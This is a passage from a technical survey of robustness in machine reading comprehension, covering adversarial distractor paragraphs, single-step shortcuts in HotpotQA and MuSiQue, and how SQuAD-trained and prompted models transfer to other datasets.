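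Training without distractor sentences can also make models slightly more resistant to them. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) slightly alters a model's numerical representation of the text during training, without changing the text's meaning. The standard version of this method raised RoBERTa's F1 by about 5% on AddSent and AddOneSent, and a version designed for reading comprehension added about 1% more. A gain of a few points on AddSent is therefore weak evidence that a method has taught a model to check names and dates.

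### Distractors and large language models

Large language models usually answer without training on the particular dataset, so they have had less opportunity to learn where its distractors are. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models from 2025 on eleven datasets, which also cover mathematics, tool use and social bias. They ran each question without a distractor and with three kinds of added text:

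- a random document;
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot;
- a "hard negative", a misleading text that a language model wrote for that question.

The datasets closest to reading comprehension are MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents. The table gives accuracy for three of the larger models.

| Model and dataset | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
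|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's score was highest without distractors and lowest with hard negatives. Random text barely affected it, but a random document lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG by 29 points. Resistance to one kind of distractor poorly predicted resistance to another.

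Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help a model answer. In reading comprehension, a generated text that contradicts the real documents is a more serious risk, because a model can answer wrongly by relying on the generated text without misreading anything. AddSent's crowdworkers checked for such contradictions.

*Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80%. That figure comes from the smallest DeepSeek model and uses a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. One tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

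Lee and colleagues also compared ways of making models more resistant to distractors. In one, they prompted the model with instructions for finding and using the relevant material. For supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they built a training set of questions with distractors, helpful hints, both, or neither. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning has it write its own and rewards the correct ones. A further version of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information before it answered. The scores below are for hard negatives.

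| Model and dataset | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With reward for finding the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 17.5 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MultihopRAG | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MuSiQue | 8.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MultihopRAG | 26.0 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
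| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MuSiQue | 46.5 | 52.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MultihopRAG | 61.0 | 64.0 | 38.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered every score here, sometimes by more than 20 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. The drop is consistent with the earlier gains from training on distractors, because BiDAF learned the whole task from SQuAD and was tested on it, whereas these models could already do the task and were trained on different material.

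Across all eleven datasets, reinforcement learning with the extra reward had the best average for every model and kind of distractor. The extra reward was less clearly useful on these two datasets, where it lowered the score in three of the six rows and prompting did about as well for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of the reported averages are also unreliable. Based on the individual scores, the 55.4% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents should be about 25%.

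Lee and colleagues also tried context engineering, which uses automatic methods to rewrite the prompt, keep notes from earlier problems or organize the material before the model answers. These methods brought little improvement. They removed only some of the misleading text and sometimes discarded information that the model needed, partly because they rely on language models that distractors can also mislead.

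Even the DeepSeek model's best result on MuSiQue, 34.3, was far below the 60.0 it had scored without distractors before any of this training. The training and test examples came from different sources, but both used random documents, random conversations and hard negatives, and Lee and colleagues generated the hard negatives for both by the same procedure. The gains from reinforcement learning are therefore evidence that the models became better at resisting new distractors of the same kinds, but it remains unknown how they would handle kinds they had not trained on.

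## Two-step questions in HotpotQA that one step can answer

One sentence of the passage is enough to answer most SQuAD questions, so a model can do well by finding the sentence that best matches the question. Multi-hop questions are meant to rule this out by requiring facts from two or more places in the text. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 112,779 such questions. In 2019, three research groups found that a large share of them could be answered in a single step.

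### How Yang and colleagues built the dataset

Yang and colleagues paired Wikipedia paragraphs by following hyperlinks. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the second usually connects the two, and they call it the bridge entity. They showed crowdworkers both opening paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. One example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his date of birth. About a fifth of the development questions instead compare two similar things, such as two basketball players by the number of teams they have played for.

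For each question, a search program then retrieved eight more paragraphs from Wikipedia, ranked by the words they share with the question. The model receives these distractor paragraphs in random order with the two original, or "gold", paragraphs and has to find the answer among all ten.

Yang and colleagues knew that some questions would need only one gold paragraph. They set aside 18,089 questions from workers who mostly wrote such questions, and used them only for training. For the development and test sets, they kept only questions that their model had not answered correctly with high confidence. In a sample of 100 questions from those sets, they judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

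That estimate leaves out the effect of the distractor paragraphs. The crowdworkers never saw these paragraphs, so they could not know whether any contained a plausible wrong answer. If none does, a model may be able to skip the first step, however carefully the worker worded the question.

### One question, two routes

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, print all ten paragraphs for one question. It asks for the former name of the animal that the founders of a reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, wanted to protect. The intended route has two steps:

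1. One gold paragraph says that the Lomako Forest Reserve was established to protect the habitat of bonobo apes, so the animal is the bonobo.
2. The other says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee, which is the answer.

A model can answer in one step by looking for the right type of answer. The question asks for the former name of an animal, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. That paragraph contains the words "formerly called", followed by the answer, so the model does not need to find out what the reserve protects.

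The search program made this possible. Most of the words in the question concern a nature reserve with a French name, so the program retrieved five other parks and reserves, two small islands and a French commune. These paragraphs could be confused with the one needed for the first step, but none mentions another animal that could be confused with the one in the second step.

### Reading one paragraph or one sentence at a time

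To see how often one step is enough, Min and colleagues trained a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine facts from two paragraphs. For each paragraph, the model produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer, then returns the answer with the lowest score. Its F1 was 67.1 on the development set, while the best model on the leaderboard in March 2019 had 69.8 on the test set.

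They also gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4. Others saw the eight distractor paragraphs and the gold paragraph containing the answer, but not the other gold paragraph, and scored 82.1. Some of the second group may have already known the missing fact.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made one step enough, taking the distractor paragraphs into account.

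| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps needed | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor? The paragraphs mention several universities. | 27% |
| Weak distractor paragraphs | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the paragraphs held one. | 35% |
| Redundant detail | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? It had only one founder. | 26% |
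| Ordinary one-step question | When was Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" released? | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | | 4% |

Better distractor paragraphs could fix the questions in the second row (35%), but not those in the next two (34%). Comparison questions were much harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that always need both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the one-paragraph model had an F1 of 54.5, close to the score from guessing between two options.

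*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests a BiDAF-based model that scores each sentence without access to the others and picks one. The chosen sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. On SQuAD, the figure was 88.0%. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer, because a sentence may contain several candidates. Still, the paper's example shows why one sentence can be enough. The question is which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company, and one sentence reads "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi."

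Chen and Durrett's second test removed the paragraphs. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the options got 68.0%, while models that also had the paragraphs and trained on the same format got 68.8% and 70.0%. This is weaker evidence against HotpotQA itself, because the random options made the test easier. If the question asks for a city and the other options are mostly people and companies, a model can pick the city without reading the paragraphs. They acknowledge that well-chosen options might be harder.

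Researchers still use the development questions. *KGCaRe* (2026) tests question-answering systems on 500 of them and describes the whole development set as hard multi-hop questions. These questions were hard for a 2018 model, but that doesn't mean they need two steps.

### Adding the missing competitor

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked at 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut in 26. They tried to block such shortcuts by adding a paragraph with a wrong answer to the second step. Their program, AddDoc, works on the gold paragraph that contains the answer. One question asks where a company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The gold paragraphs say that he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and that this company is "Headquartered in Mumbai". AddDoc makes three changes:

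1. It copies the second paragraph and replaces the answer with a similar word, so the company is now in Delhi.
2. It replaces the company's name with the title of a random article, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". Without this change, Delhi would be a second correct answer.
3. It adds the copy to the passages in place of a distractor paragraph, along with a real paragraph that mentions the random title. Otherwise, a model could learn to reject any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.

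A model that only looks for the word "headquartered" now has two cities to choose from, but Mumbai is still the one connected to Sachin Warrier. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the added text contradicted the correct answer.

The table gives exact-match scores for two recurrent models. One is an ordinary single-step reader. The other focuses on a different part of the question at each of two steps and is also trained to find the bridge entity. The adversarial set contains up to four altered copies of each answer paragraph.

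| Model | Ordinary training, original test | Ordinary training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, original test | Adversarial training, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Single-step, also trained to find supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, also trained to find supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

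When the single-step model failed after ordinary training, its answer overlapped an added paragraph 96.3% of the time. Training on altered examples recovered most of the lost performance, and moving the added paragraphs to the front made almost no difference. But AddDoc produced the added paragraphs for both training and testing, so these results show resistance only to new distractors of the same kind. Training the single-step model to find the supporting sentences helped even without altered examples, probably because it could no longer succeed by finding the answer alone.

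Gains after retraining can also come from new shortcuts. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractor paragraphs with the ones their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer, which lowered the model's F1 from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.1, even though the model processes each paragraph separately and so cannot have learned to connect them.

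Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague. They recommend the question about Corliss Archer because "what government position" gives a model few words to match, and another paragraph could easily mention a second person with such a position. Min and colleagues used the same question as an example of a shortcut because only one actress in the supplied paragraphs had held a government position. Vague wording makes a competing answer possible, but to prevent the shortcut, the supplied paragraphs must also contain one.

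### Disconnected reasoning

A high score from a one-paragraph model shows that a dataset allows a shortcut, but not how much other models rely on it. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried to measure that reliance for any given model in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020). They say a model uses disconnected reasoning when it reaches the answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

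Suppose that a question Q comes with a set of paragraphs C, of which f₁ and f₂ support the answer. The test runs the model M twice, each time without one of the two:

a₁ = M(Q, C without f₁), a₂ = M(Q, C without f₂)

It then keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model did not need both facts. In the bonobo example, "pygmy chimpanzee" would be just as easy to find without the paragraph about the reserve. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's ordinary F1 and its F1 on this test as the part of its score it could get by disconnected reasoning. They attribute the rest to combining facts.

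This subtraction left only 17.5 points of XLNet's ordinary F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. It left about the same number for the much simpler recurrent model from 2018, so most of XLNet's improvement over that model was in answering from separate facts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and its score hardly changed, as expected.

The remainder of 17.5 probably understates how often XLNet combined facts, because a model might connect two paragraphs when it has both and still guess correctly when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that the test unfairly penalizes a model that already knows the missing fact, which is a bigger problem with large language models.

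They also proposed a stricter way to score HotpotQA. Each question appears three times, once with both gold paragraphs and once with each of them missing. To get any credit, a model must recognize which version has enough information. A model that picks the only animal paragraph would fail, because it would label the information sufficient with or without the paragraph about the reserve. An XLNet model trained specifically to use disconnected reasoning had an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 under the new rule. The rule also worked better than Jiang and Bansal's added paragraphs, and the two together worked best.

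### MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset built to prevent such shortcuts. Let p be the probability that a model answers any one step correctly, and r the probability that it can answer the last step without the earlier ones. A model that does all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while one that skips to the last succeeds with probability r. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.75, doing all the steps is better for two-step questions (0.81) but worse for three-step questions (0.73). The dataset is designed to keep r below pᵏ.

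HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote whole questions at once, which made the reasoning hard to control. Trivedi and colleagues instead started with single-step questions from SQuAD and four other datasets, and joined two when the answer to one was a name in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

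A pair stays in the dataset only if trained models fail two tests. If q₂ is the second question, a₁ the answer to the first and C the set of paragraphs, the conditions are

M(q₂ without a₁, C) ≠ a₂, and M(qᵢ, no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ for both questions

The first condition removes questions whose last step is too specific. In one HotpotQA question, the reader is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then find the satirical novel he is best known for. Only one person in the paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. Trivedi and colleagues propose an alternative in which the last step is to find just a novel, and the paragraphs mention three people known for one.

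MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. A one-step model scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets, and the gap between people and models was about three times as wide. As with SWAG, the filter guarantees only that the models used for filtering failed. A newer model may be able to skip a step because it has memorized a fact, such as who succeeded Sam Nujoma. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses the dataset, evaluating models on all 2,417 answerable development questions.

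### A false path with two steps

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, first repeated the older tests on large language models from 2023. Without the paragraph containing the bridge, Llama-2-13B still scored an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 on a similar set of complete examples, so it could answer many questions in one step. But AddDoc's paragraphs had no effect on Mixtral, and the two Llama-2 models did slightly better with them.

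AddDoc's paragraphs are easy to dismiss because they lead nowhere. Nothing in the passages connects Sachin Warrier to a company called Valencia Street Circuit. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built pairs of false paragraphs that form a complete path to a wrong answer. One of their questions is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. They proceed as follows:

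1. They take a version of the question that people have already split into two: which arena was it, and how many does it seat?
2. A program changes a detail in one of these questions, such as "home games" to "playoff games".
3. GPT-4 invents an answer to the changed question, the Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a paragraph saying that the team played its playoff games there.
4. GPT-4 writes a second paragraph, which says that the Maple Leaf Arena seats 4,500.

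The two fake paragraphs replace two of HotpotQA's distractor paragraphs. According to the real paragraphs, the team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. A model can reject the false reasoning path only by using the word "home" in the question.

The table gives F1 before and after the change. In the last two columns, "related" means the false paragraphs form a path, and "unrelated" means they come from different false paths. Longformer is an encoder model that Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

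| Model | Two false paragraphs | Four false paragraphs | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 → 36.5 | 40.9 → 26.1 | 47.3 → 32.1 | 43.6 → 36.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 43.4 | 67.6 → 46.2 | 69.0 → 52.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 72.7 → 51.3 | 65.3 → 49.7 | 71.6 → 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 78.5 → 43.1 | 75.3 → 51.3 | 80.1 → 54.9 |
| Longformer | 81.0 → 66.1 | 85.1 → 50.7 | 80.2 → 62.6 | 84.6 → 61.6 |
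| GPT-4 | 87.1 → 79.9 | 91.1 → 77.0 | not compared | not compared |

GPT-4 was the most resistant, though Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 examples, all with related paragraphs. GPT-3.5 lost 45% of its score when given four false paragraphs.

Related false paragraphs hurt both Llama-2 models and Mixtral more than unrelated ones did, probably because each related paragraph makes the other more believable. With a related pair, a model that picks the Maple Leaf Arena in the first step can then find its seating capacity, whereas an unrelated pair leads no further than the first step. The difference is small for Llama-2-70B, which lost about 16 points against 13, and reversed for GPT-3.5 and Longformer. A second comparison is more consistent: all four large language models in it, including GPT-3.5, lost less when every false paragraph answered only the second step. Longformer lost more,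 as a model that mainly matches words would.

A model that follows the false path has combined two paragraphs, so its mistake is different from the one-step shortcut. The mistake is closer to the overstability that Jia and Liang described.

The human test is weaker evidence than Bhuiya and colleagues suggest. Five people answered 49 multiple-choice questions after reading only the relevant sentences, and were right 70.6% of the time on average. Pooling their answers raised this to 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false paragraphs don't affect people, but nobody answered the same questions without those paragraphs. Some of the examples are also debatable. A playoff game can be a home game, so the Maple Leaf Arena comes close to being a second correct answer.

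All these language models date from 2023 or earlier. The misleading texts that Lee and colleagues added to MuSiQue also lowered the scores of models from 2025. But they did not design these texts as linked false steps, so the lower scores don't show whether the 2025 models still find a complete false path harder to reject than a single misleading paragraph.

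## SQuAD-trained models on other datasets

A model with a high SQuAD score may have learned to read, or only habits that work on questions written the way SQuAD's were. Testing it on another dataset is one way to find out, and doesn't require writing distractor sentences. But datasets differ in many ways at once, so a low score on a new one can have causes other than shortcuts.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

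Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on other datasets without further training. Its F1 was 86.5 on SQuAD, 56.2 on QuAC, which has questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles, and 35.6 on TriviaQA, which has questions written by trivia enthusiasts. When they trained BERT on all the datasets together, it scored 72.5 on TriviaQA and still got 85.4 on SQuAD. BERT could therefore learn both, but training on SQuAD alone did not prepare it for trivia questions. The TriviaQA test had only 300 questions, so its scores are imprecise, but not by enough to explain the 37-point difference between the two training methods.

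Talmor and Berant (2019) compared more datasets in *MultiQA* and took 75,000 training questions from each, so that none had the advantage of size. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
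| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset scored best. The SQuAD model did worst on SearchQA, which pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from web searches. These clues are usually statements, so they lack the question word that a SQuAD model uses to identify the type of answer. Models transferred much better between SearchQA and TriviaQA, probably because both datasets combine trivia with web snippets.

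SQuAD-trained models also lose a larger share of the score on NewsQA and HotpotQA than models trained on those datasets lose on SQuAD. A NewsQA model reached 77% of a SQuAD model's score on SQuAD (60.4 against 78.0), while a SQuAD model reached 69% of a NewsQA model's score on NewsQA (31.8 against 46.0). A HotpotQA model reached 70% on SQuAD by the same measure, and a SQuAD model reached 49% on HotpotQA. Comparing raw scores would exaggerate the asymmetry, because even models trained on NewsQA or HotpotQA score poorly on those datasets. Talmor and Berant also used a hard version of HotpotQA, in which a search program retrieves all ten paragraphs, so the ones a question needs may be missing.

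Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on each of five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and tested the models across datasets with unanswerable questions included. On SQuAD 2.0, the model trained on that dataset scored 75.6 F1, while those trained on the other four scored between 39.4 and 53.5. On QuAC, no model trained on a different dataset scored above 21.6. Sen and Saffari conclude that some test sets are easier than others.

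That is probably true, but the SQuAD scores are poor evidence for it. The best model trained on another dataset scored only a few points above the roughly 49 that a program gets by always declining to answer. In another test, Sen and Saffari deleted every question, and BERT still scored 49.5, mostly by getting the unanswerable ones right.

### What differs between datasets

SQuAD's answers average three words and QuAC's average fourteen, according to Sen and Saffari. If a SQuAD model finds the right place in a QuAC passage but returns only three words of a fourteen-word answer, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/14, so its F1 is only 0.35. The model has learned to give shorter answers than QuAC's, which is a real fault in a general question-answering system, but it may still have understood the question.

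The datasets also differ in what their question writers saw. SQuAD's crowdworkers saw the passage, while NewsQA's question writers saw only the headline and a summary of each article. TriviaQA's saw no passage at all, because the dataset's makers searched for one afterward. This probably reduces the word overlap between question and passage, which would make the word-matching cues in SQuAD less useful.

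Sen and Saffari measured overlap as the share of each question's words that also occurred in its passage. As overlap increased, more of their five models correctly answered the answerable questions, but fewer correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones. This suggests that the models treated shared words as a sign that the passage held an answer, including on datasets they had not trained on. If questions with high overlap were simply easier, the models should have done better on both kinds.

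Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to differences in the passages, the wording of the questions and the skill a dataset tests. They can partly separate these, because some of their datasets differ in fewer ways than others:

- HotpotQA and WikiHop both have multi-hop questions about Wikipedia text, but WikiHop's questions are database entries and not sentences. BERT trained on HotpotQA had an exact match of 10.2 on WikiHop, compared with 52.9 for BERT trained on WikiHop itself. Question wording is the likeliest cause.
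- Two versions of TriviaQA have the same kind of trivia questions, one with Wikipedia pages and one with web snippets. Replacing a recurrent model with BERT raised the score of a SQuAD-trained system by 12.5 points on the Wikipedia version and by 5.8 on the snippets. BERT learned its general language skills partly from Wikipedia, so familiar text may explain the larger gain.

Neither comparison is perfectly controlled, since a Wikipedia page and a set of snippets also differ in length and in how often they repeat the answer. Yogatama and colleagues did not try to separate the causes. They also report a score of 56.2 for a SQuAD-trained BERT on QuAC, while Sen and Saffari report 20.2. One team removed the unanswerable questions and the other kept them. Since two tests of nominally the same thing can differ by 36 points, a single transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers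 prepared the data.

### The MRQA shared task

A 2019 competition encouraged researchers to build models that would transfer to other datasets. For it, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (*MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, 2019) converted eighteen datasets to a single extractive format. They removed unanswerable questions and discarded the options from multiple-choice questions, so every answer was a span of the passage. They then divided the datasets into three groups.

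| Role | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Training | SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions |
| Testing, with sample questions available to the teams | BioASQ, DROP, DuoRC, RACE, RelationExtraction, TextbookQA |
| Testing, hidden until the end | BioProcess, ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR, QAST, TREC |

The twelve test datasets included science abstracts, film plots, school exams and lecture transcripts. Ten teams entered, and Fisch and colleagues ranked them by average F1 across all twelve. The winner, D-Net from Baidu, scored 72.5, compared with 61.8 for the organizers' baseline, a large BERT model trained on the same six datasets. The gain was almost as large on the hidden datasets (10.0 points) as on those with sample questions (11.5), so it did not come only from adapting to the samples.

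Most of the improvement probably came from better pretraining. D-Net combined two newer encoder models, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0, and the three best entries all used XLNet. D-Net also beat the baseline by 7.8 points on new questions from the six training datasets, so it was a better model in general. Another team tried to improve transfer directly by training BERT so that its internal representations were hard to use to identify which dataset a question came from. This raised the score of the smaller version of BERT by 1.9 points and that of the larger one by only 0.4.

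Fisch and colleagues also checked whether the baseline just needed a few examples of each new dataset, following Liu, Schwartz and Smith's reasoning that a model can fail because it has not seen the right examples. They fine-tuned it separately on the sample questions from each of the six datasets that had them. Its average rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction, where the questions come from templates. Unfamiliar conventions therefore explain some, but not most, of the baseline's weakness.

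### New questions written in the same way

Comparisons between existing datasets leave too many differences uncontrolled. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) removed most of these differences by writing new SQuAD questions. They used the original instructions, worker qualifications, hourly pay (adjusted for inflation) and data-cleaning steps, and matched the passage lengths. They changed only the source of the text, using new Wikipedia articles for one test set and *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products for the others.

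"The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models" (Miller et al., 2020) tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on new questions about passages from four sources. Compared with the original SQuAD test set, average F1 fell by 1.5 points on Wikipedia, 3.8 on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

For a human baseline, Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practicing on 500 SQuAD training questions. The table gives their F1 scores and those of some of the models.

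| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People did about as well on Amazon reviews as on new Wikipedia articles, so the Amazon questions were not badly written or impossible to answer. XLNet matched people on Wikipedia text but was more than ten points behind them on reviews.

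These tests also bear on a separate suspicion about leaderboards. Researchers had submitted models to the same hidden test set for years, keeping the ideas that raised the score, so some of the improvement could have been luck on those particular questions. Miller and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting. Let L be a model's error, S the old test questions, D the kind of text they came from, and S′ and D′ the new questions and their source. The difference in error is then

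L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S − L_D is the effect of tuning models to the old test, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of changing the text source, and L_D′ − L_S′ is the effect of chance in drawing the new questions. With new Wikipedia articles, the source is nearly the same and chance contributes only about 0.6 points, so any large difference should come from overfitting to the old test.

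Plotted against scores on the old questions, the models' scores on the new ones formed almost a straight line, with a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99 (where 1 means a perfect fit). Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of about 0.9 points on questions that no one had seen. If researchers had overfitted the test, the later models would have kept gaining on the old questions while their scores on the new ones leveled off. The slope is slightly below 1 because the best models lost a little more than the weaker ones. But people lost 2.7 points on the new questions, as XLNet did, and years of leaderboard submissions can't have affected human scores.

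The relation stayed nearly linear on the other sources, with slopes of 1.02 for the *New York Times*, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. Models that did better on SQuAD also did better on product reviews, which would be hard to explain if they had learned only quirks of Wikipedia questions. They may still have been taking shortcuts, because the new crowdworkers followed the same rules as the old ones and also had the passage in front of them. A model that matches words could therefore do well on all four new tests.

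To explain the losses on Reddit and Amazon, Miller and colleagues sorted questions by answer type, by the grammatical difference between the question and the answer sentence, and by the reasoning required. For each classification, they calculated a model's F1 in every category, then used the share of questions in each category of a new test to predict the model's score on it. Answer type and grammar accounted for only a small part of the drop, and reasoning for almost none. For example, questions that needed several sentences made up 16.7% of the samples from both the *New York Times* and Amazon, but the models lost far more on Amazon. The controlled comparison therefore rules out answer conventions and annotation rules as the main cause, but does not identify what makes informal text harder.

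### Fine-tuned and prompted models

All these models were trained on thousands of questions from some dataset and could have learned patterns specific to it. A prompted model has less opportunity to do so. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and fifteen other datasets, including Miller and colleagues' four. Some models were fine-tuned on SQuAD, some were prompted with one or four SQuAD examples, and others were given no examples.

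Better SQuAD models tend to do better everywhere, so Awadalla and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness. They drew a trend line β through the fully fine-tuned models, which predicts a model's average F1 on the other datasets from its SQuAD score. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

effective robustness = F1(other datasets) − β(F1(SQuAD))

Fine-tuned models of different designs were all close to the line, and size made little difference among versions of BERT and GPT-2. Two training methods intended to make models more robust did not help either. Prompted models were well above the line.

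The best prompted model did about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, which scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD. Prompted models avoided a loss mainly because they lacked the extra SQuAD points that fine-tuning brings, so the result does not show that they were better readers. The comparison may also favour prompting, because it sets a large prompted model with a middling SQuAD score against much weaker fine-tuned ones, and the larger model's advantage could come from its pretraining.

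A further experiment makes fine-tuning the more likely cause. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned several GPT models on sets of 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions. As the number of questions grew, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. Since the pretraining was the same each time, the models must have been specializing in SQuAD.

When the prompt included examples, Awadalla and colleagues cut the test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably hurt the prompted models. Most SQuAD passages are shorter than that, but SearchQA's average about 750 tokens, so the cut must have removed many answers. SearchQA was one of the few datasets on which most prompted models had no advantage.

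### Larger models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) asked in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* whether larger models had closed the gap. They fine-tuned nineteen models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and also prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples. They counted a model as robust if it scored over 90 on its own dataset and lost no more than three points on another. Several models met this standard in sentiment analysis and some other tasks, but none did in reading comprehension.

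Among SQuAD-trained models with an F1 of at least 85 on SQuAD's test questions, a change of dataset lowered scores far more than Jia and Liang's distractors did. The best F1 on NewsQA was 66.6, 24.9 points below the same model's SQuAD score. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, the best was 66.5, a drop of 26.4 points. On AddSent, which contains the distractors, the best was 84.1, a drop of 9.7 points.

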